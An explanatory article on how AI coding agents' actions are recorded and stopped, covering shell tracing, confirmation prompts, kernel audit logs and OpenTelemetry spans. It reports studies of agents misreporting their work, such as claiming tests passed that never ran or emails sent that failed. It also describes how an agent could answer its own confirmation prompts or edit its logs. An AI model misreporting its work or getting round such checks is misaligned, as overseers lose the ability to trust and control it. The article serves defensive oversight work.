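# Observing what AI agents do: execution traces, confirmation points and after-the-fact logs

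## How a tool-calling agent works and what records it leaves

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are programs that run commands, edit files, search the web or send messages when the model calls them. Without tools, a language model produces only text, so it can draft an email but a person or another program has to send it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic of how its customers use its models, also defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. Nearly half of the tool use in that study was for software engineering, and much of the research evidence on what agents do also comes from coding agents.

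People who hand work to an agent may later need to establish what it did, whether it had permission and who was responsible. An agent is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence to answer those questions. Developers have three main ways of providing this evidence. Software can print each command as it runs, as Unix shells do with `set -x`. It can stop at a confirmation point and wait for a person to approve or refuse the next step. Or it can keep a structured log, with named fields such as time, tool and arguments, that people and programs can search afterwards.

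The need has grown as agents have become able to change things as well as read them. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, catalogued 177,436 tools that developers had published for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside software, and sorted them by whether they read data, analyse it or change something. Tools that change something rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein measured use by counting downloads of software packages, although Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, repeat the number as a measure of what agents use. Only 3,854 of the 19,388 MCP servers (the programs that offer the tools) had download data, and the method counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server. Stein cautions that the result may mostly show what developers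 are trying out.

Counts of actual calls give a lower share. *EPISTEME* (2026), which has coding agents declare a purpose for every tool call, recorded 6,998 calls over 400 completed runs, and 2,126 of those calls (30%) changed something. The agents themselves declared which shell commands were read-only, so the true share could be higher. The two numbers are compatible because agents now mostly come with tools that act, but a coding agent still spends most of its calls gathering information and running tests.

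### One turn of the loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, follows a small job through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README, the text file that introduces the project. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, then works through a cycle, the tool-calling loop:

1. The harness assembles a prompt. It contains standing instructions, the available tools and the arguments each accepts, the folders the agent may write to, the rules on when to ask permission, the current folder and finally the user's message.
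2. The model returns either a closing message or a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to run something. In Bolin's example the request names the tool `shell`, the command `cat README.md` (which prints the file) and the folder to run it in. It also carries an identifier.
3. The harness parses the request and compares it with its permission settings. Depending on those settings, it may stop here and ask the user.
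4. The harness runs the command and adds the output to the conversation under the same identifier.
5. The harness sends the lengthened conversation back to the model, which either requests another tool call or ends the turn with a message such as "I added a diagram to explain the client/server architecture."

A single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls, and a user who has stepped away may read nothing but the closing message.

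The model only writes a request, and the harness acts on the README. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes the sequence this way: "The model proposes, the harness mediates, and the environment changes." The harness is therefore the obvious place to record actions and to stop them.

The harness does not control or record everything, though. Bolin points out that Codex's sandbox (the restricted environment that limits what a command can reach) covers only Codex's own shell tool, and that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. When a tool runs on another company's machine, the harness has only the request and the reply, and any record of what happened in between is in the other company's logs. The conversation is not a complete record either, because Codex replaces it with a shorter, partly encrypted version when it grows too long for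 the model. Anyone who wants the full history needs a separate log.

### Where a record can be made

A turn offers five places to make a record.

| Point in the turn | What a record made there holds | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The tool and arguments the model asked for | The harness, copying the model's output |
| Approval decision | The person's answer, and ideally what the person saw | The harness |
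| Command as run | The command in its final form, with its output or error | The shell or other tool |
| Effects | Changes to files, databases or remote accounts | The operating system or the remote service |
| Final message | An account of the work for the user | The model |

Harnesses commonly store the earlier rows as structured logs. In OpenTelemetry, an open standard for such logs, each timed operation is a "span" linked to the operation that started it.

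Using one row as evidence for another often leads to errors. Anthropic examined a sample of 998,481 tool calls and found agents ordering financial trades, but could not determine whether any money moved. Some of the calls may have been simulations, and even a complete record of requests would not show whether a trade was real.

A command's effects can differ even more from what its text suggests. Python programs load shared code by name, and a file in the project folder with the same name as a standard module can load in its place. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) tested agents in workspaces where such a file had been planted. The agent ran the planted code in 62 trials, but its final report mentioned the security problem in only 13 of them. In some of those 13 reports, the agent wrongly denied that the code had run. Inspecting the folder afterwards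 was also unreliable. The planted code left a marker file when it ran, but some agents deleted or overwrote the marker, and one agent that had never run the code happened to save its own report under the marker's name. The researchers could tell these cases apart by matching the agent's commands to a file-system log kept independently of the agent.

At the end of a turn, the agent's message to the user can contradict a tool's output. In one example from *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent runs that go wrong without any attacker, an email tool returns a failure, but the agent tells the user that it sent the email. The benchmark's annotators label the action and the later report separately because an agent can get one right and the other wrong.

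### Execution trace, stated reasoning and self-report

An execution trace is an ordered record of the steps an agent ran, produced by the software that ran them. The model's stated reasoning is text it generates along the way about what it intends to do and why. A self-report is the agent's account of what it did, usually in its final message. All three can appear in the same window, which may be why people confuse them, but only the trace comes from something other than the model.

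Stated reasoning is the hardest to use as evidence. Codex's harness receives a summary of it, with the rest encrypted. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, found reasoning text in only 11.5% of the 5,851 coding sessions they studied, with a median length of 40 characters. Even a full statement of intent would not be evidence that a command ran. The text also may not reflect what produced the model's answer. Tool records can show whether the agent opened a file it claims to have read, though not whether its stated reasoning produced the answer. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, limit their definition of "overclaiming" to contradictions that can be checked in this way.

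Agents' reports on their own work leave out most of what they did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared agents' final messages in real developers' sessions with the harness's log of tool calls. On average, a message referred to 9.4% of the actions. Some omission is unavoidable, since the median session had 59 actions and a summary that listed them all would be too long. Claims that the log doesn't support are a bigger problem. One message read "All tests pass" after a session in which the agent had searched through the test files but never run a test. Another said the agent had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the project, but the log contained no push. The further an agent had strayed from its original plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the log.

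It is less certain how often reports contain false claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model judge each claim, but it agreed poorly with their own hand coding, and they declined to draw conclusions from its error rate. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) themselves annotated 435 reports from the same collection of sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.24%).

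In a controlled test, Smyth and colleagues gave twelve models file-review jobs small enough to fit in the model's working memory. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent did not open all the files it was supposed to review, even though reading a single distinctive line of a file was enough to count. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent's final message either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. The exact percentages may not carry over to other work, because file review is a narrow task and a language model sorted the final messages into categories. But the coverage figures came straight from the tool records, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

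A trace is good evidence of what an agent did, but it doesn't always show whether the action worked. In one case from Yang and colleagues, an agent edited a database setup routine to fix it and stated that the missing tables would now exist. Any trace would confirm the edit, but the routine still discarded every instruction it was meant to run, and the user found out by restarting the server and getting the same errors. A trace supports a claim about an outcome if it includes a step that checked that outcome, and quite often that step is missing.

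### Recording and stopping

A record does not prevent an action, even if it appears before the action runs. With `set -x` on, the shell prints a command and immediately runs it, so a deletion can finish before anyone has read the printed line. Someone watching a live trace can stop the steps that have not happened yet, but preventing a particular action requires execution to pause before it.

A harness can wait for approval, get it and keep no record of who agreed to what. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, treat approval gates and observability (the means of seeing what a system is doing) as separate dimensions of harness design, and a builder can supply either without the other. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification also lists them separately. It recommends that software connecting to tools ask for confirmation of sensitive operations, show the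 user a tool's inputs before the call, and log tool use for audit. The July 2026 revision, Model Context Protocol (2026), recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, but states that the protocol itself mandates no particular way of involving the user, which leaves room for products that never ask for approval.

A requirement to wait for confirmation can be written into the model's prompt or enforced by the harness. Codex's prompt includes rules on when to seek permission, but they work only as far as the model follows them. Under enforced confirmation, the harness does not run the action without a recorded decision, whatever the model writes.

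Even an enforced stop protects only as well as the person understands what is on the screen. In one of the booby-trapped workspaces, a Python command awaiting approval would look ordinary. Zhu and Cai warn against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control, and statistics about oversight call for the same caution. Anthropic estimates that 73% of the tool calls in its sample appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. The estimate comes from Anthropic's own model, which had limited context, and it does not show whether the human read anything. The same study found that only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, which may be more useful to know. If that figure is roughly right, a harness could interrupt the person only for a small set of actions that need real attention, provided it can recognise them in advance.

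### Four questions to ask of any record

The same four questions apply to a shell option, a permission prompt or a statute.

- What does the record contain? Requests, decisions, commands, effects and reports are different things, and keeping all of them is expensive. Srikumar and Nguyen take the example of a bank that uses agents to sign up new customers, and argue that logging every model call, reasoning step and tool call there would cost too much to be practical. The data would also lie scattered among companies that do not share it.
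- When does the software write it, relative to the action? Only a record made beforehand can inform a refusal. But a record made beforehand cannot confirm that the action succeeded, or even that it took place.
- Who writes it? A log from the harness or the operating system is independent of the model's account of itself. It loses much of that value if the agent's tools can reach the log and edit it.
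- Who reads it in time to do anything?

The last of these is the easiest to neglect, because a system can keep excellent logs that no one reads. Engineers use the term "detection delay" for the time between an action and someone responsible learning of it. Srikumar and Nguyen report that in March 2026 an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone noticed. More detailed logs would have helped Meta explain what happened, but they would have shortened the delay only if a person or an automated alarm was monitoring them in real time. Someone also has to review what alarms flag, and security teams already miss real signals among thousands of daily alerts. Srikumar and Nguyen therefore recommend that companies monitor agents heavily where they can do serious damage, such as in compliance checks on loan applications, and lightly where they summarise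 meeting notes.

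## The Unix shell: set -x traces and scripts that stop to ask

A shell reads commands such as `ls` or `rm`, interprets them and starts the programs that carry them out. Bash is the most familiar shell, and a shell script is a file of commands for it to run. Administrators could watch scripts run and make them pause for confirmation decades before anyone connected a language model to a shell. Those methods still work on agents, because an agent's commands go through the same shell as a person's.

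*TraceLab* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions from the SyFI research group at the University of Washington, gives an idea of how much agents use the shell. The second release holds 743,819 tool calls by 52 users of Codex and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By SyFI's count, 423,280 of those calls (56.9%) launched shell commands, which took up 56.6% of the time spent in tools. The first release came from the group's own everyday work, and 52 users is a small sample, so the share could be quite different elsewhere.

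One shell call often contains several actions. *Breaking Down Bash Commands in TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) split each call into the programs it starts and found that 84.2% of Claude's shell calls ran more than one program, with an average of 5.62 per call. For Codex, the figures were 28.7% and 1.53. A log with one entry per tool call is therefore a fairly coarse record, especially for Claude. The text of a call also doesn't always show which programs it will run. The paper's parser could not fully identify them in just over 1% of calls, sometimes because the program's name was a variable.

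### How set -x works

Suppose an agent wants to clear a project's cache and sends its shell tool a short script containing this line:

```
rm -rf "$TARGET"/cache
```

The `rm` program deletes files. With `-r` it deletes a folder and everything inside it, and with `-f` it ignores missing files and doesn't prompt for confirmation. `$TARGET` is a variable, which the shell replaces with its current value before running the command. The agent expects `TARGET` to hold the path of the project folder, but it was never set. The shell therefore replaces `$TARGET` with nothing, and `rm` receives the path `/cache`, a folder at the top of the file system.

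Shell programmers call this replacement expansion. POSIX, the standard that The Open Group publishes for Unix-like systems, fixes the order. The shell first fills in variables, arithmetic and the output of any embedded commands. It then splits the result into words, replaces wildcards such as `*` with matching file names, and removes the quotation marks. With `set -x` on, the shell prints each command "after it expands the command and before it executes it". For the example, the trace reads:

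```
+ rm -rf /cache
```

The plus sign comes from a variable called PS4, which holds the prefix for every trace line. The shell expands PS4 afresh each time, so the prefix can carry changing information. Bash keeps the time in EPOCHREALTIME, to the microsecond, and the current line number in LINENO. With `PS4='+ $EPOCHREALTIME line $LINENO: '`, the trace might read:

```
+ 1791360000.482913 line 3: rm -rf /cache
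```

The value needs single quotation marks because with double ones, the shell would fill in the time only once, when it set PS4, and every line of the trace would have the same timestamp.

Some trace lines begin with two or more plus signs, because Bash repeats the first character of PS4 when one command runs inside another. The tutorial *Debugging BASH scripts on the command line* traces a script that calls `add_one "$(add_two "$1")"` with the number 1. The inner call appears as `++ add_two 1`, and the outer call, with the inner result filled in, as `+ add_one 3`. A function call does not add a plus sign, so the command inside `add_one` gets only one. Each plus sign stands for one level, which Chet Ramey, who maintains Bash, describes as one pass through the shell's cycle of reading, parsing and executing (Ramey, 2020). Adding the variable FUNCNAME to PS4 puts function names in the trace.

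By default the trace goes to standard error, where programs write their error messages. A harness that returns standard error to the model will mix trace lines with real errors, and both will take up space in the model's limited context window. Bash can send the trace to a separate file instead, though POSIX does not require this feature. According to GNU's *Bash Variables*, this is done by setting BASH_XTRACEFD to the file descriptor, or number, of an open file. Debian's *set-x1.sub*, a copy of one of Bash's own tests, opens a trace file as descriptor 4, sets BASH_XTRACEFD to 4 and turns tracing on.

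Harness developers can turn on tracing themselves instead of relying on the model to write `set -x`. Bash reads the startup file named in BASH_ENV before it runs a script, so a `set -x` in that file turns on tracing for every Bash script the agent starts. A script can still turn tracing off with `set +x`. POSIX doesn't specify whether the trace must include that command, and historically `sh` printed it while `ksh` did not. In shells that omit it, a reader can't tell from the trace whether the script ended or kept running untraced.

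### Two records of one deletion

Suppose the harness's log of tool calls contains `rm -rf "$TARGET"/cache`. The command looks like routine housekeeping, and it shows that the model meant to delete a cache inside a folder set by a variable. But the log does not include the value of TARGET when the command ran. A reader who assumes it was the project folder will wrongly conclude that the agent deleted the project's cache.

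The line `rm -rf /cache` in the shell trace shows which directory the command targeted, but it omits the variable in the original command, which is the evidence of a mistake. An agent that had typed `/cache` on purpose would have left the same line. To find out whether the deletion was an accident, an investigator needs both the trace and the command as the agent wrote it.

Bash and other POSIX shells can produce both at once. The `-v` option prints each line of input as the shell reads it, before expansion, and `set -xv` turns on the two options together:

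```
rm -rf "$TARGET"/cache
+ rm -rf /cache
```

The trace still doesn't show whether the command deleted anything. A program reports success or failure with a number called its exit status, where zero means success. Because of `-f`, `rm` returns zero whether it removed ten thousand files from `/cache` or `/cache` never existed.

Neither record leaves time to step in. In the TraceLab data, common file utilities such as `grep` and `ls` typically finish in a few to tens of milliseconds.

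`set -u` would have prevented this accident. It makes the shell treat an unset variable as an error, and GNU's *The Set Builtin* adds that a shell running a script will then exit. Bash would have printed a message such as `line 3: TARGET: unbound variable`, and `rm` would never have started. The trace would have contained no `rm` line, because the shell prints a command only after expanding it. A harness would normally pass the error message to the model, which could then set the variable and try again.

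However, `set -u` does nothing about a variable that exists but is empty. This happens easily, for instance when a script fills TARGET with the output of a command that prints nothing. The command would then expand to `rm -rf /cache` as before. Writing `"${TARGET:?}"/cache` makes the shell stop with an error if the variable is unset or empty. The colon is easy to forget, and without it the check lets an empty value through. Neither check helps if TARGET holds the wrong folder, so someone still has to look at the path.

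### Scripts that ask first

Shell scripts have several ordinary ways to show a person what is about to happen. These ways differ in what they display and in what happens if the person refuses.

| Method | What the person sees in the example | If the person refuses |
|---|---|---|
| `read -p`, which prints a question and waits for a line of input | Whatever the script's author wrote | Whatever the script's author wrote |
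| `rm -ri`, which makes `rm` ask before each removal | Questions that name `/cache` and the files in it | `rm` leaves that item and goes on to the next |
| `xargs -p`, which builds commands from a list and asks before each | `rm -rf /cache` | `xargs` skips that command |
| A dry run, which prints commands without running them | `rm -rf /cache` | Nothing has run yet |

The wording matters most with `read -p`. If `TARGET` is empty, the double-quoted prompt `"Delete $TARGET/cache?"` appears as "Delete /cache?", and an attentive person may catch the mistake. The prompt "Clear the cache?" would hide it because the path isn't shown.

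Aliasing `rm` to `rm -i`, as many people do, would not have helped here. Bash does not expand aliases in scripts by default, and even where it does, the `-f` later in the command cancels the `-i`. An agent that habitually writes `rm -rf` therefore turns off the confirmation prompt without anyone having decided that it should.

The simplest dry run puts `echo` in front of the command, so that the shell expands the line and prints it. The shell's own `-n` option is less useful because it only checks syntax. It never expands `$TARGET`, so the example passes. Even with `echo` in front, the shell still runs any command embedded with `$(...)`, and a `>` on the line still overwrites the file it points to. A dry run also can't show what a step will do if it depends on files that an earlier step would have created.

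All of these methods were designed for a person to type the answer. When an agent runs the script, the question may go to the agent instead. Codex has a tool called `write_stdin`, which it uses to wait for or continue a command that is still running, and an agent that can type into a running program can type "y". It can also pipe in a stream of "y" answers from the standard `yes` utility. If the harness provides no input, `read` fails immediately, and a script that doesn't check for this carries on to the deletion. A confirmation inside a script stops an agent only if the answer has to come through a channel the agent cannot write to.

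In *Do-nothing scripting* (2019), operations engineer Dan Slimmon describes a script that guides a person through a tedious manual procedure, such as setting up an account for a new colleague. The script prints the instructions for one step, waits for the person to carry it out and press Enter, then moves on to the next. It automates nothing at first, but the person is less likely to skip a step or lose their place. Each step is a separate function, so a programmer can later replace the instructions with code, one step at a time.

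An agent could replace one of the functions in such a script, with the pauses before and after it kept so that the person can review what the agent proposes. A do-nothing script is a weak record, though. It keeps no log unless its author adds one, and even then the log shows only that someone pressed Enter. Long runs of such prompts can also lead people to stop reading them, which is a problem with agents' permission prompts too.

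### Bash's DEBUG trap

Bash can pause before every command in a script without any change to the commands themselves. A trap is an instruction that the shell carries out when a certain event occurs, and Bash carries out a DEBUG trap before each simple command. Torre (2021), in a message to a Bash mailing list, gives a trap that uses `read -p` to display the script's name, the line number and the coming command, and then waits for Enter. On the example, it would display something like this:

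```
[clean.sh:3] rm -rf "$TARGET"/cache?
```

This is the text before expansion, so the dangerous part is still hidden. The trap gets it from the variable `BASH_COMMAND`, which the Bash manual defines as the command now running or about to run. The manual does not specify whether expansion has happened by then, but users' reports suggest it has not. In *BASH_COMMAND* (Murrell, 2006), a trap meant to print the variable's contents printed the literal text `echo $BASH_COMMAND`. That was a trap for errors, but it used the same variable.

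According to Levit (2023), in *[PATCH] consistent BASH_COMMAND, DEBUG trap, xtrace order*, Bash handles a simple command by setting BASH_COMMAND, then running the DEBUG trap, and then printing the `set -x` line. If TARGET were empty, someone who used the trap to ask for confirmation and also turned on `set -x` would approve `rm -rf "$TARGET"/cache` and see `+ rm -rf /cache` only as the deletion began. The trap could also print the value of TARGET, but its author would have to know in advance which variable mattered. Having the trap expand the whole command is risky, because expansion runs any embedded commands before the person has approved them.

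On its own, the trap only pauses the script. Bash's reference page, as distributed by Arch Linux, describes an option called `extdebug` that makes Bash skip the next command if the trap returns a non-zero status. The option also extends the trap to functions and to commands embedded in other commands, which it otherwise doesn't cover. One of Bash's tests, GNU's *dbg support2.tests*, sets `x` to 1, uses the trap to skip the command that would change it to 2, and then prints `x` again.

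A script has no built-in way to detect that someone refused a command. Ramey (2017) explains that Bash counts a skipped command as successful because a command that never ran had no reason to fail. If the skipped command was the test in a `while` loop, the loop runs forever. In the example, if a person refused the deletion, the script would continue as though the deletion had worked. Unless the trap also prints a message, the model gets no sign of the refusal and may well report to the user that it cleared the cache. Refusing a `cd`, the command that changes folder, can be more dangerous than allowing it, because the commands that follow will run in the old folder.

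The DEBUG trap can enforce a stop, but it shows the text least useful for deciding whether to allow the command. It suits a programmer stepping through their own script, who can check a variable when in doubt. It would be a poor way to supervise an agent unless someone changed what the prompt displays and how a refusal reaches the model.

### What a shell trace leaves out

A shell trace shows only what the shell itself handles. When a script runs `python cleanup.py`, the trace shows that one line and none of the files the program deletes. This gap is large for agents, because Python programs seem to account for much of their commands' running time. Zhu and colleagues found that Python made up only 3.7% of the programs that Claude's shell commands started, but more than half of the running time they measured. For Codex the figures were 10.0% and 35.7%. They could time only calls that ran a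 single program, which were 15.3% of Claude's shell calls, so Claude's running-time figure covers a small part of its work. A DEBUG trap has the same gap, and one approval of the command covers everything the program does.

A trace line may also not show which program ran. According to the documentation of Oil, a newer Unix shell, ordinary `set -x` does not distinguish a command built into the shell from a function or a separate program. If someone put a different program called `rm` where the shell looks first, the trace would still show `+ rm -rf /cache`.

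Bash leaves redirections, which send a command's output to a file, out of its traces. If the agent's script also contained `echo "" > "$TARGET"/settings`, the shell would overwrite a file called `/settings`, but the trace would show only `+ echo ''`. A Bash trace alone is therefore not enough to list the files that a script changed.

The shell prints each trace line before it runs the command, so the line cannot include the command's output or exit status. The debugging tutorial partly fixes this by putting `$?`, the status of the most recent command, into PS4. Each trace line then shows the exit status of the previous command, but the last command's status is lost because no line follows it. A structured log that the harness writes after each tool call can record the output and status of the whole call, but usually not of each program inside it.

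Commands that run at the same time can garble the trace. In *bash ps4*, vsoch twice ran a small script that piped the output of one command into another. One run printed `+printenv` and `+grep HOME` on separate lines. The other printed `++printenv`, followed by `grep HOME` with no plus sign. The post does not establish the cause, but both commands start at about the same time and write to the same place, so their trace lines probably got mixed together. Someone who knew that an extra plus sign marks nesting would mistake `printenv` in the second trace for a command inside another command. Adding the process number, BASHPID, to PS4 makes it easier to sort lines from parallel jobs, but it can't repair a line that two processes have written over.

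Expansion can reveal secrets as well as mistakes. If a command includes `$API_TOKEN`, the tool-call log contains only the variable's name, but the shell trace contains the token itself. If the trace goes to standard error and the harness returns it to the model, the token also reaches the model's provider and the stored conversation. Turning tracing off around sensitive commands avoids this but leaves a gap just where an investigator might want to look. SyFI was stricter with the data it published, removing the arguments of every command. That protects its users, but it would reduce the example to `rm`, and nobody could tell a harmless deletion from a disastrous one.

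Finally, the shell writes the trace with the permissions of the user who started it. If the agent runs under that user's account, its tools can edit or delete the trace file, and a careless cleanup command could delete it by accident. Sending the trace straight to another machine, or to a program running under a different account, makes later changes harder. The agent can still turn tracing off, though, and proving to an outsider that the record is complete requires signed records.

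### Recording from the operating system

Recording system calls can fill many of these gaps. A system call is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, and every program has to make one to open a file, start another program or use the network. The recording therefore does not depend on the shell, and it covers Python programs as well as `rm`.

The `strace` utility prints the system calls of a program and, with the right option, of every program it starts. In the example, it would show `rm` starting with `/cache` as an argument, then each deletion and its result, so a reader could tell whether `/cache` existed and which files were deleted. It would also list the file that a redirection opened, which a Bash trace leaves out. However, `strace` slows a program down because it interrupts it at every system call it follows. In *strace Wow Much Syscall* (2014), the performance engineer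 Brendan Gregg ran a program that does almost nothing but make system calls, and it took 442 times as long under `strace`. Ordinary programs slow down far less, but few people would leave `strace` running on an agent all day.

Linux has a lighter tool for continuous use, the audit system. An administrator writes rules for which events to record, such as every program start or every change in a certain folder. The kernel produces the records, and a background program called `auditd` saves them. Each record includes the time, the process, the account and whether the system call succeeded. Since `auditd` runs with administrator rights, an agent can edit the log only if it has those rights too. The load depends on the rules, and a rule that matches every file access on a busy machine will produce too many records to read.

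Newer tools use eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, checked programs inside the kernel when chosen events occur. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes one built specifically for agents. The tool reads the agent's messages to and from the model on the user's machine, at the point where software encrypts or decrypts them. It also records system events such as program starts and file accesses. It links the messages to the events using which process started which, how close together they occurred and whether the same text appears in both. The tool needs no changes to the agent's code. By its developers' own measurement, the overhead is less than 3%, which is low enough to leave it running, but the overhead might be higher for an agent that starts thousands of short programs.

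Linking the streams addresses the main weakness of kernel records, which is that they show actions without reasons. A log showing that `rm` deleted `/cache` does not include the variable TARGET, the project folder the agent intended or the user's request. AgentSight can put the model's request next to the deletion, so an investigator could see both `"$TARGET"/cache` and `/cache`. But the match is an inference, and AgentSight uses a second language model to interpret the result. Any reasoning text it captures is still the first model's own account of what it was doing. Kernel records also cover only the local machine. If the agent had asked a cloud service to delete the cache, they would show little more than an encrypted connection.

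A more basic problem is that many people run coding agents under their own account, and the audit system records which account a program ran under. The agent's deletion then appears in the log under the user's account, and an investigator has to trace the chain of processes back to find out whether the agent or the person started it. Giving the agent a separate account without administrator rights makes its actions easy to identify and keeps it away from the audit log.

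## OpenTelemetry: structured logging around a tool-calling loop

A shell trace covers one script on one machine. A company that runs thousands of agent sessions also needs to find the session where something went wrong and check whether the same mistake happened in others. OpenTelemetry, which engineers first used to follow a request through the separate services behind a website, suits this job. It supplies a data format, libraries for writing records in that format, and naming rules called semantic conventions, which are meant to give records from different programs the same field names. The operator chooses where to store the records.

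### Wrapping a tool call

Adding this kind of logging doesn't require changes to the model or the tools. The developer puts a wrapper around the part of the harness that runs tool calls. In Python, a minimal one looks like this:

```
with tracer.start_as_current_span("execute_tool shell") as span:
    span.set_attribute("gen_ai.operation.name", "execute_tool")
    span.set_attribute("gen_ai.tool.name", "shell")
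    span.set_attribute("gen_ai.tool.call.arguments", command)
    output = run_shell(command)
    span.set_attribute("gen_ai.tool.call.result", output)
```

The first line opens a span and records the time. The next three lines add attributes, or named values, to the span. Then the harness runs the command and waits for it to finish. The wrapper stores the output as another attribute, and the span closes when the indented block ends. If the tool raises an error, the library still closes the span and marks it as failed.

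All the spans from one piece of work, such as answering a user request, share a trace identifier. Each span also has its own identifier and stores the identifier of its parent span, the operation that started it. Viewing software uses these links to draw the run as a tree, with each tool call under the agent run it belongs to. In OpenTelemetry, "trace" means this whole tree, whereas a shell trace is a flat list of printed commands.

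### What the conventions for agents cover

An `invoke_agent` span covers one run of an agent. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives it fields for the agent's name and version, and for a conversation identifier that connects runs in the same session. Calls to the model get their own spans, usually named `chat`. An `execute_tool` span covers one tool call, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines its main fields:

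| Attribute | What it holds | When software should record it |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | `execute_tool` | Always |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | The tool's name, such as `shell` | By default |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | The identifier of the model's request | By default, if available |
| `error.type` | The kind of error | If the call ended in an error |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | What the model passed to the tool, such as a command | Only if the operator opts in |
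| `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | What the tool returned | Only if the operator opts in |

With the default settings, the span for a deletion shows only that the agent used its shell at a certain time and that no error occurred. User messages, model replies and standing instructions are also opt-in. OpenTelemetry explains that this content is often large and sensitive, so storing it can be expensive or conflict with privacy rules. Operators who want it can put it directly on the spans, which suits test environments. For production systems with large or sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the content in a separate store with its own access controls and putting a reference on the span. The document lists a common format for those references as work still to be done, so an investigator may have to learn each company's own scheme.

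In April 2026, the agent conventions had "Development" status, so they could still change. Libraries built on version 1.36.0 or earlier are supposed to keep sending the old format unless the operator sets an environment variable. Two agents that both support OpenTelemetry can therefore use different field names, and a search written for one may miss records from the other.

### The deletion as a set of spans

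Take the script from the shell example, in which `$TARGET` was never set and `rm` received the path `/cache`. If the operator had opted in to recording content, the harness might produce these spans (with shortened identifiers and only the relevant line of the script):

```
invoke_agent tidy-bot
  trace 4f9a   span 01   parent none
  07:59:52.310 to 08:00:06.904
  gen_ai.conversation.id = conv_381

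chat example-model
  trace 4f9a   span 02   parent 01
  07:59:58.102 to 08:00:00.455

execute_tool shell
  trace 4f9a   span 03   parent 01
  08:00:00.471 to 08:00:02.816
  gen_ai.tool.call.id = call_77
  gen_ai.tool.call.arguments = rm -rf "$TARGET"/cache
  gen_ai.tool.call.result = exit status 0, no output
```

A shell trace can record when a command started, but the span also has an end time. This script took 2.3 seconds, which is long for a file utility. That suggests `rm` had a lot to delete, although another line of the script could have taken up the time.

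The spans also help an investigator trace the cause of the deletion. The parent identifier links the deletion to the agent run, and the conversation identifier links it to everything else in that session. To find the exact model reply that requested the deletion, the investigator would look for `call_77` in the model's messages, which the harness stores only if the operator opted in to those too. The biggest practical gain is probably search, because one query can find every tool call in the past month whose arguments contain `rm -rf "$`, across all users and machines.

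These spans don't contain the expanded path `/cache`. If the script runs with `set -x` on and the harness captures standard error as part of the tool's output, the result attribute will include the line `+ rm -rf /cache`, along with any secrets that `set -x` prints.

The wrapper also creates only one span per tool call, so finding out which files a child program deleted requires operating-system tracing or spans that the program itself creates.

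### How records go missing

A span has no end time or result until the operation is over, so OpenTelemetry libraries normally send it only after it closes, usually in a batch with others. If a command crashes the harness, the span for that command is the most likely to be lost, and the stored log then ends with the harmless step before the command. The `invoke_agent` span is missing too, since it would have closed last, so the remaining spans refer to a parent that isn't in the log.

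Batching also delays the records for anyone watching live. Claude Code sends its events every five seconds by default, according to gentic.news' *How to Enable Claude Code's OTel Logging for Better Security and Debugging*, so the deletion above could easily finish before the first record of it left the machine.

Operators often keep only a sample of traces to save money. If the software chooses which runs to keep as they start, it can't base the choice on what they will do, and at a 10% sampling rate about nine out of ten accidental deletions will leave no spans. Choosing at the start of each tool call would hardly be better, because the only attribute that OpenTelemetry lists as important for sampling tool spans is the operation name, which is `execute_tool` for both `ls` and `rm`. Some systems wait until runs have ended and keep those with errors, but `rm -f` reported success, so that rule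 would discard this run too. For auditing, a better rule is to keep every run that changed something, though this costs more and requires a way to recognise changes. Content in a separate store may survive even if the trace is discarded, because OpenTelemetry recommends uploading it regardless of the sampling decision.

Redaction removes the arguments of calls that are logged. According to a setup guide from the security company Panther, Claude Code redacts prompt text by default and includes detailed tool parameters only when the operator sets `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS=1`. Like SyFI's removal of arguments, this protects users but can hide what the agent deleted. Operators have to decide what to log before an incident, because they can't recover text that was never stored. Filtering out known secrets and keeping the rest of the command is a reasonable compromise, although filters will miss some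 secrets.

Finally, a tool that runs outside the wrapper leaves no span. OpenTelemetry notes that application code often runs tools directly, and encourages developers to add spans by hand for calls that automatic logging misses. If they forget one, the log looks the same as if the agent had never used the tool. If the operator has kept the model's messages, an investigator can look for tool requests that have no matching `execute_tool` span. That check won't find a background process that was started by one of the agent's commands and kept running after the span closed.

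### AgentTrace: writing a record before the call

Logging a tool call before it runs can reduce how much of the record is lost in a crash. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a Python package that wraps an agent's public methods. Before each method runs, the wrapper writes a "start" event with a summary of the arguments. Afterwards it writes a "complete" event with the duration and a summary of the result, or an "error" event if the method failed. These events go to both a local file and OpenTelemetry. If the file survives a crash, a start event with no matching completion shows what the agent was doing when the process died.

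AgentTrace sorts its records into three "surfaces", which share trace identifiers:

- The operational surface holds the agent's method calls, with their timing and results.
- The cognitive surface holds prompts, model replies and any reasoning or plans that the software can extract from them.
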